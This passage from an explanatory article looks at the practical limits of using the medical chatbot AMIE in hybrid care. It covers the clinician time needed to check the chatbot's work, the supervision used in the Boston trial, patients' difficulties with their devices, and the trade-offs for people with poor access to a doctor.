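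Careful checking also uses some of the time that hybrid pathways are supposed to save. In the example, checking takes a third of the 1,500 minutes needed for 100 appointments of 15 minutes each. That would be a large saving, but only if few patients needed to be seen afterwards. The Boston trial used more doctors' time than usual care, because one doctor watched the conversation and another saw the patient. A clinic would presumably drop the live supervision in everyday use, but the trial can't show how safe AMIE would be without it.

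Some patients also need help using the chatbot. About 7% of the Boston participants could not finish because of problems with their devices, and supervisors had to guide others through the set-up. Older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. Among the rural Polish patients, more than 42% thought they lacked the skills to use AI, and over 86% considered support from medical staff important.

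The amount of clinician time required matters most to people who can't easily see a doctor. Most people find it easiest to accept a chatbot that takes a history before a visit, but this doesn't help someone who can't get the visit. Clinicians could each help more people by approving a chatbot's drafts or taking only the harder cases, but each patient would get less of their attention. Someone who would otherwise use only ChatGPT may think that worthwhile, while someone with a regular GP may not.
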